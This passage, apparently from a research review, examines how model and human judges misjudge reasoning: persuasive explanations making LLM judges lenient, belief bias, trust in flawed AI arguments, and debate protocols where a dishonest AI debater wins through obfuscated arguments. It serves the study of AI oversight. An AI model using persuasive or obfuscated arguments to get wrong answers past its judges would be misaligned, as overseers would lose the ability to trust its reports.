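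In Cai and colleagues' experiment, supporting explanations mostly increased leniency. The average threshold fell by about 0.4 with each kind of explanation, while average discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. For example, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 41 percent of the wrong answers and 21 percent of the right ones without an explanation, but only 13 percent and 2 percent with the model-written reasoning. Its $d'$ rose slightly, from 0.6 to 0.8, even though it caught far fewer errors.

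The shift barely changed overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points on average because the extra right answers that judges accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. An overseer should therefore look at the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The researchers ran all the judges that have a reasoning setting at its lowest level, so a judge that reasons for longer might be harder to sway. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

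The same formula changes the comparison between people and models in VAIR. People marked down 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions but also 16.9 percent of the sound ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.6. GPT-5 caught far fewer flawed solutions, but it marked down only between 3 and 10 percent of the sound ones, so its $d'$ was between 1.4 and 1.9. GPT-5 was clearly more lenient than people, but not clearly worse at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. o1 was worse than people at this ($d'$ at most 1.2), and Claude Fable 5 was better (at least 2.3).

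### When the argument helps the judge

An argument should sometimes help a judge, since it may contain a visible mistake. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with text questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Judges saw the same answers with and without the long reasoning that had produced them. They answered "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection could mean only that the judge was unsure.

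In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2 percent right. Weaker judges accepted its answers more often after seeing the reasoning. Two of the stronger judges accepted them less often, and their accuracy rose from 63.4 to 76.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8 to 84.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors.

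That may be true, but most of the answers were wrong, and a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 76.8 percent of the time. Converting the published results into separate rates for right and wrong answers gives a less flattering picture:

| Judge | Who wrote the answers | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | $d'$, without → with reasoning |
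|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw Qwen's reasoning, it accepted far fewer wrong answers but also stopped accepting many right ones. Neither it nor DeepSeek-V3.1 got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both became stricter, which raised their accuracy because wrong answers were common. On another set of questions, which required combining several facts, seeing the reasoning did not improve the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-4o.

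The last two rows are the most worrying. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a stronger model, and its reasoning probably sounded more plausible even when its answer was wrong. After reading that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers, up from 12 percent without it. It also accepted fewer right answers, so leniency alone doesn't explain the change, and a stricter threshold would not have fixed it.

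These judges date from 2025 or earlier and had to give their verdicts immediately, so current models that reason first may do better. But the models they judge have also improved, so an overseer needs to know whether judges are improving as fast as the arguments they assess.

An argument can also lead a judge to reject a right answer. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen's reasoning and left its answers unchanged. Although 45 percent of the answers were right, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49 to 18 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24 to 1 percent. GPT-4o accepted 39 percent when the facts came at the end instead, perhaps because a judge that reads them first distrusts everything that follows.

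### Keeping the two marks apart

An overseer could try to prevent these effects by hiding the argument from the judge who marks the answer and hiding the answer from the judge who marks the argument.

Cai and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both tested hiding the argument by having judges rate answers alone. This clearly helped against DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. It made the multimodal judges reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Hiding the argument works only if the judge has another way to check the answer, such as the patient records in Ghafouri's hospital experiment, so an overseer who does this should still show the judge the sources.

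None of these four studies tested hiding the answer. Both Sun and colleagues and Taşaltı and colleagues swapped right answers for wrong ones, which gives the judge a new reason to reject the solution. Hiding an answer completely is difficult because the last few steps usually reveal it and a strong judge can work it out. Factored evaluation at least hides the answer from the judges of the early steps.

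Telling the judge to ignore the answer isn't enough. In a stricter prompt, Sun and colleagues told four open models to fail any solution with gaps or invented premises, even if its answer was right. All four still did much worse on VAIR than on the controls.

Cai and colleagues tried five instructions against persuasive explanations, including a warning that the explanation might bias the judge. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection rate for wrong answers by a quarter. Telling it to work out an answer before checking the proposed one came second, raising the rate by 13 percent. These gains are relative, so from a starting rate near 30 percent, a quarter more is only 7 or 8 points. The effects also varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised one Gemma model's rejection rate by 23 points and lowered an InternVL model's by one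 point.

Working out the answer first protects a judge from a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, but it also led many of the judges in VAIR to approve flawed reasoning. They solved the problem, saw that the answers matched, and marked the steps leniently. An overseer who uses this instruction should probably give it only to the judge of the answer and have another judge mark the steps, though these studies didn't test that division either.

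Taking several votes doesn't solve the problem. When Taşaltı and colleagues required all three of Qwen3.6's readings to approve a solution, it accepted 28 percent of the consistent wrong answers, down from 54 percent. But it also accepted only 81 percent of the unaltered solutions, down from 98 percent. It accepted solutions with a wrong number in the middle just as often as unaltered ones, so the stricter rule made the judge reject more solutions without making it any better at noticing that error.

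Taşaltı and colleagues recommend testing any judge on a few hundred solutions that contain planted errors but reach the right answer before relying on its marks. If the judge approves the altered solutions as often as the originals, its approval is little evidence that the reasoning is sound. An overseer could also run the opposite test by attaching good explanations to answers known to be wrong and counting how many more of them the judge then accepts.

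## How well do people judge steps in flawed arguments?

People, like model judges, can let an argument's conclusion affect how they judge its reasoning. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion is not. It resembles the answer confirmation bias of model judges, except that people usually start from general knowledge rather than a worked-out answer.

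### Believable conclusions

The best-known experiments on belief bias are in Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Students read a short passage containing two premises and said whether a conclusion had to be true if the passage was true. In one example, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow from the premises, because both would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

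By swapping the terms around, the researchers made valid and invalid arguments for both kinds of conclusion. These are the shares that students accepted:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

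In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The later results were less extreme, but students still accepted about two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Students in the third experiment were instructed twice to answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

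Some students thought aloud as they worked. In about a quarter of these recordings, the student mentioned a premise first and then the conclusion. When the argument was invalid but believable, those students wrongly sided with their beliefs 54 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for students who mentioned only the conclusion and 78 percent for those who mentioned the conclusion before the premises. Reading the premises first may help, or careful reasoners may simply tend to read that way.

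Evans and colleagues considered several reasons why belief had a stronger effect on invalid arguments. People might check the logic only when they dislike a conclusion, but the recordings gave this little support, because students turned to the premises almost as often for believable conclusions. Students may also have felt free to follow their beliefs because the premises of an invalid argument did not contradict the conclusion. The materials may have contributed too, since other students had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

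Later researchers have disputed whether believing a conclusion makes people reason worse or only makes them more lenient. Applying the earlier formulas to the second experiment gives some support to both views. Discriminability ($d'$) was about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, while the threshold ($c$) rose from −0.7 to 0.4. But figures pooled from many people can be misleading. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) used a more detailed model and concluded that people only demand less evidence for believable conclusions. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex arguments but not for simple ones. If so, leniency is the main concern with simple arguments, and poorer reasoning may add to it in complex ones.

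Changing the task can apparently remove the bias. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people showed no belief bias in two experiments where they saw two arguments side by side and had to say which was valid. This makes sense if the problem is leniency, since someone who has to pick one argument can't accept both. An overseer could use this format to compare a suspect argument with a repaired version, but would seldom know in advance that exactly one of them was valid.

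### Checking written proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden asked eight university students specialising in mathematics or mathematics teaching to read other students' arguments. Each argument was supposed to prove that if 3 divides $n^2$, then 3 divides $n$. The readers identified which arguments were proofs about as well as if they had guessed. They tended to concentrate on surface features, and Selden and Selden suspect that neither the readers nor their teachers realise how limited the readers' ability to judge proofs is.

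One way to fail at this theorem is to prove its converse. Suppose someone writes that $n = 3k$, so

$$n^2 = 9k^2 = 3(3k^2)$$

and therefore 3 divides $n^2$. Each line is right, but the argument starts from the claim that 3 divides $n$, which is what it was supposed to prove. Some undergraduates accept arguments of this kind. Checking the algebra more carefully would not help them, because they need to compare the first and last lines with the theorem. Mathematicians usually notice the problem.

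In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of first-year students and research mathematicians as they checked short proofs. Students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. Mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more, which is consistent with checking whether one line follows from another.

But the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short argument was valid. Some of this disagreement is about gaps, because a step that seems obvious to one reader may seem unjustified to another. If an overseer hires a single expert, the verdict may therefore depend as much on that expert's standards as on the argument. The proofs in this experiment had to be simple enough for first-year students, though, so the results may not carry over to research papers.

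Experts also don't check every step the same way. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians check arguments. Sometimes they constructed a rigorous proof of a step, and at other times they reasoned informally or tried examples. Trying examples can quickly show that a general claim is false, but a few successful examples don't prove it true. If an expert marks a step correct, the overseer should ask how the expert checked it.

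### Missing an error and trusting anyway

*Critical or Compliant* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied moral judgements, where readers can't look up the right answer and there is no agreed standard of correctness as there is for proofs. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture and a short description of a situation, with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning had no planted errors. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was not in the picture or description.

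Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Half of the verdicts were correct, meaning they matched the labels in the collection the scenarios came from.

| Planted error | Reasoning flagged, all | Flagged, correct verdict | Flagged, incorrect verdict | Average trust (1–7) |
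|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4% | 27% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 31% | 48% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 51% | 78% | 2.2 |

Participants missed most of the omissions. People in the VAIR experiment likewise did little better than guessing when a step was missing. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Omissions are also the errors an overseer is most likely to encounter. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine ordinary reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases.

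People caught more errors when the verdict was incorrect, but they also raised far more false alarms. For omissions, $d'$, which measures how well people told flawed reasoning from sound, was about 1.3 with a correct verdict and 0.6 with an incorrect one. For contradictions it was 1.9 and 1.5. These differences are uncertain because a false-alarm rate of 4 percent is hard to measure precisely, but there is no sign that an incorrect verdict improved people's discrimination. It seems to have made them more suspicious of sound and flawed reasoning alike. This is somewhat reasonable, because someone who is sure a verdict is wrong has some reason to think the reasoning contains a mistake.

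Participants who noticed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 2.0. Those who missed one gave it 3.1, nearly the same as the 3.2 from people who had read reasoning with no planted error. So a person's trust is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound unless that person is good at finding errors.

The researchers could not assign people to notice an error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noticing one. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 64 percent of the people who missed an error had seen a correct verdict, compared with 40 percent of those who caught one. People trusted correct verdicts much more than incorrect ones, whether or not the reasoning was flawed, so part of the gap between 2.0 and 3.1 probably comes from the verdicts.

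The researchers also varied how confident the wording of the reasoning was. Participants flagged 50 percent of the reasoning when it used hedges such as "might" and 41 percent when it used words such as "definitely", though they trusted the system about equally. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include the clean reasoning, so confident wording may partly have made people less willing to flag anything.

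### When people know that the model is usually right

Participants in that experiment knew nothing about the system's record, but an overseer usually knows something about it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) worry in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators who believe a model is competent will look for reasons to agree with it.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining the transcripts from that study. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

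They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The message counts are weak evidence for this, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But the strategy could explain the result, because someone who knows a few things the model doesn't can beat it this way without evaluating any of its reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

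Recchia and colleagues then ran a small experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people using it were right 69 percent of the time. Another group, who also saw a model-written argument for each answer, were right 73 percent of the time, still no better than the model alone.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave them more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, the participant went through these stages:

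1. Estimate how likely each of the two answers was to be right.
2. Read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revise the estimate.
3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and give a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not help, as participants who had them were right 73 percent of the time and the others 74 percent. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so people who spent 16 hours on research did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer unread.

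The research raised participants' confidence more when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they had learned something. But their confidence also rose, on average, for the wrong answers. Participants often explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

It can be reasonable to become more confident after a fruitless search. Suppose a person is 75 percent sure of each answer, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 40 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the person should become

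$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} = 0.83$$

or 83 percent sure. But if the search exposes an error, confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence after the search should therefore be 0.6 × 83 percent, or 50 percent, well below the original 75. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up instead, so they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, or treated support for one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

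Poor guidance may have made this worse. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant who followed the other suggestions could confirm a series of true but unhelpful facts and become more convinced of the wrong answer.

Everyone in this experiment received the same description of the model's record, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from that description. All the evidence about wrong answers comes from only twelve questions in specialised fields, where online material might itself have been misleading.

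### Changing how people see the steps

An overseer can make the argument easier to check instead of suggesting what to research. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with three interactive displays. The first revealed the steps one at a time with matching colours for each quantity, the second presented them as lines of code, and the third drew them as a graph with arrows from each value to the values calculated from it. All three kept a summary of the problem beside the solution.

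The researchers randomly assigned 125 university students to one of the four formats. Each student checked ten solutions to grade-school problems and had to name the faulty step in any solution they judged wrong.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

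The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90 percent, higher than the average score with any of the displays. Because each student saw only one sound solution, it is hard to distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. The second column is better evidence, because a suspicious student still has to find the step with the error.

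The differences between the interactive displays were not statistically significant, so the arrows may not be what helped. The coloured steps had no arrows and still accounted for most of the gain. The exact significance levels are also doubtful because Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

These solutions had only four to seven steps. ReasonDiag, the tool from Chen and colleagues that shows which premises each step relies on, is meant for much longer solutions. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, several of whom said they couldn't connect conclusions to premises when a model kept correcting itself.

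One later participant used ReasonDiag on a question about how many times a baseball player had batted in the 1977 season. He followed the links back from the answer and found that the model had first recalled a statistic, flagged as uncertain, and then treated it as established without any new evidence. He also found that the model had started to consider another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison. Readers of plain text often miss such omissions.

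Anecdotes like this are most of the evidence that ReasonDiag improves people's judgement. Its users rated it highly, but their ratings don't show how often they judged correctly, and there was no comparison group working from plain text. One participant complained that when many lines crossed, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". The tool's many false alarms could also mislead people. About 44 percent of them arose because the software wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. Users can clear those together by checking the early step, but only if they are willing to overrule the software.

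An attractive presentation does not always help. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) tested proofs with audio commentary and animations that drew attention to the logical links. Students who used them understood the proofs about as well as students with ordinary text when tested immediately, but remembered less later. The test measured comprehension, not the ability to find errors, but the result is a reason to be cautious about tools when the only evidence for them is that people say they like them.

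So far, the displays that Zhou and colleagues tested have the strongest evidence of improving people's judgement of steps, at least for short arithmetic. ReasonDiag has been shown only to make its users feel more able to judge. Online research gave people some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them more confident in the wrong ones. Adding model-written guidance to the research gave no further benefit.

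None of these experiments told people which kinds of error to look for, though doing so would be easy. When Park and colleagues gave a model judge a list of error types that included omissions, it caught 79 percent of the omissions, up from 31 percent with a generic question, and raised no more false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, the judge caught 90 percent but also flagged half of the clean reasoning. An overseer who tries such a list with people should therefore include plenty of sound arguments in the test and ask people to identify the faulty step as well as give a verdict.

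## Can an opposing debater expose the flaw?

The judges described so far had to find flaws by themselves. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which may know as much as the first and wins by exposing a mistake. A fairly weak judge may then be good enough, because confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose the shopping bill has 1,024 lines, and the only mistake is still the line that prices six boxes at \$17 each as \$112. One AI system defends the total, and its opponent says the total is \$10 too high. The first system gives a subtotal for each half of the bill. The opponent agrees with one subtotal and disputes the other, so the first system splits the disputed half again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single line. The judge multiplies 6 by 17, gets 102, and rejects the total.

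This is recursive debate, in which each round breaks down one disputed claim and the judge rules only on the small question at the end. Factored evaluation would have required someone to check all 1,024 lines. Here the judge checks one and can provisionally accept the other 1,023, because two systems with opposite interests agree on the subtotals that cover them. That agreement is weaker evidence than checking the lines, since the opponent can win by exposing one mistake and has little reason to point out a second.

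*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system writes a long program, and the other claims one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a library (a package of ready-made code). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to look up which version is installed, and doesn't need to understand the program.

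An opponent can also accept every claim and dispute only whether the claims support the answer, as in the ice-cube puzzle.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could let a judge with modest computing power settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the step to dispute, but real debaters can't always find it.

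### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, to show how recursive debate can go wrong. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody has published them.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors, and supports this with two sub-claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one sub-claim is false, but can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. Eventually the judge examines one narrow range, which almost certainly contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

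The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever says there is a flaw, because the honest debater may also need a long argument, such as a proof that the fast test is reliable. The dishonest debater can then raise the same objection, that the proof must contain a mistake, even though the debater can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one, because a single false step is enough to make the conclusion false.

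Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and the dishonest one has a single flaw. If the judge checks 100 random steps of the dishonest argument, all of them will be correct 90 percent of the time. A judge who started 50 percent sure that an argument was honest should be only about 53 percent sure after checking 100 random steps and finding them all correct. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

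Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that experts would probably have found a mistake in the proof by now, whereas nobody would expect them to have found the factors. The experts' failure to find either is then good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the other argument. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments where the honest debater has no such explanation, and they thought they could make one for every physics puzzle they had been studying. An expert may know the answer to such a puzzle from experience with similar problems, without being able to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

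Honest arguments about the puzzles were also long. The researchers laid out less than half of two such arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. At the ends of the finished branches, the two sides' confidence in a claim differed by at most four percentage points, with one side nearly certain and the other 96 percent sure. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

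They concluded that an overseer can rely on debaters to vouch for an argument if it is short enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. For example, if it would take 100 flawed steps out of 1,000 to overturn a conclusion, and the conclusion is wrong, 30 random checks will find at least one flaw about 96 percent of the time.

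### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first proposed in 2025, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The prover gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimate favours its answer.
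2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including to their combinations.
4. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply for the larger claim with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the earlier figure was wrong in the direction it predicted, and loses if the error was in the other direction.
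5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and that verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

In each round, the prover's gain is

$$w \, s \,(v - p)$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability, $v$ is the probability that the new estimates imply (or the judge's verdict, 1 or 0), and $w$ is the stake. The prover's prediction $s$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

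In the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, the prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each is empty. The estimator can determine that one range contains the factor but not which one, so it gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true and a zero percent chance that all ten are true. These figures are consistent with its earlier estimate that the number isn't prime, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

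The prover now picks a range and predicts that 90 percent is too low. Suppose, for brevity, that the judge could settle the matter immediately. With a stake of 1, the prover gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Predicting "too high" also averages zero. The prover can profit only if it has better information than the estimator about where the factor is.

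If the prover is honest and the estimator is not, the same rules work against the estimator. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20 percent. It can correct itself in the next round, losing 0.8 times the stake if the prover has predicted "too low". Or it can stay consistent by giving some true sub-claims probabilities that are too low. The prover then picks the worst of these, and the debate continues until the estimator corrects itself or the debate reaches the human judge. Because the stakes grow, the prover's final gain outweighs its earlier losses.

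The theorem has two parts. First, if the prover knows the right answers to its sub-claims and its argument is stable (a condition explained below), it can get a positive average payoff against any estimator, however powerful. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, with a limited amount of extra computing power, that keeps the prover's average payoff roughly proportional to how often its answers are right. So if the prover and estimator both learn to play well, and the prover can nearly always find a stable argument, the prover should end up answering nearly every question correctly.

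The second part holds even when the argument isn't stable, so debaters don't benefit from obfuscating. But it proves only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run that procedure. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so the result suits arguments that split into only a few sub-claims per round.

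The two systems also need similar abilities. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that both sides have the same knowledge in the theorem, and that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator can't counter. Overseers should therefore be wary of using an older model as the estimator for a newer one.

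### Which arguments are stable?

Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out wrong, and these errors may be related in any way. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if

$$P(\text{the larger claim comes out wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small errors in the sub-claims can't add up to a big error in the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, removing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If errors fall on a random quarter of the favourable studies, each has a 25 percent chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear. So $\rho$ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. Similarly, $\rho$ would be 2.25 if 90 percent of the studies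 were favourable and 11 if only 55 percent were.

By contrast, suppose a proof needs all 20 of its steps, and their errors never coincide. The chance that the proof fails is then 20 times the chance that any one step fails, so $\rho$ is 20. A dishonest estimator could lower its probability for a true conclusion from 100 to 20 percent while being off by only four percentage points on each step. To do the same in the drug example, it would have to be off by at least 20 points on some of the studies, and the prover could point to one of those.

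The drug report from the start has about four steps, all necessary, so its $\rho$ is also about 4. That doesn't make the report robust, but a judge can check all four steps. The stability condition matters most for arguments that are too long to check.

The number of debates that developers must run before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. Here is what that means for two long arguments, by a rough calculation:

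| Argument | Final claims | $\rho$ | Rounds | $\rho^d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that needs every step, split in half each round | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| A claim with three true sub-claims, any two of which are enough, each supported the same way | 729 | 1.5 | 6 | 11 |

For the proof, debate saves nothing over picking steps to check at random. For the second argument it saves a great deal.

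Better rules probably can't remove this difference. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol in which honesty is each side's best policy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy can depend on the prover's in complicated ways. But the paper also proves that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed sub-claim. All earlier debate theory makes this black-box assumption, so further progress would require relaxing it.

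Many ordinary arguments mix both structures. A criminal case may rest on five independent witnesses to the same event, and losing one changes little. It may instead rest on a blood sample that passed through five laboratories, where one mix-up ruins the evidence. A programmer can support a claim that some code works with many overlapping tests, or with a single chain of reasoning about what each function does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the two kinds of claim differently, for example by requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

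Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of the first version but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she says that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Solving them requires telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. She also took the stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate. The first version defined stability differently from the 2026 version, which also corrects an error in the main theorem. The 2026 condition admits such arguments if $\rho$ is large enough, but a large $\rho$ has the drawback shown in the table.

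Barnes sees reason for hope because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most questions, or debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

Another gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed and correct rule for working out a larger claim from its sub-claims. Most arguments in ordinary language have no such rule, so in Brown-Cohen and Irving's informal account, the judge decides in each round whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier one. A judge who thinks that two recovery rates establish that a drug works would misjudge the fit, even if the probabilities for both rates were perfect.

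### People debating about stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known human experiment since the physics debates. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories. Each judge saw a hard reading-comprehension question with two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer, and the interface confirmed that their quotations were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

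For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference ($p = 0.04$). The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage (judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies), probably because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers and at using evidence.

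In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had withheld key evidence from them. The researchers recorded no such mistakes in debates, where the opponent could quote the missing passage. This is encouraging for cases like the drug report, where the problem is a missing fact that someone else knows.

Having an opponent didn't help if the opponent argued badly or the judge paid too little attention. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages come from only about 25 debates. Judges were also overconfident, and when they were at least 95 percent sure, they were right only 88 percent of the time.

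Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments. This is evidence that capable people who want to win don't always use such arguments, but the setting also made them unlikely. The honest debater had the whole story and could usually find the sentence that refuted a false claim. The debaters never had to defend a long chain of sub-claims, and on average the judge saw only 3.5 percent of the story. So the experiment tested whether an opponent who can find the flaw can explain it to a judge, whereas the physics debates had problems when the opponent couldn't find it.

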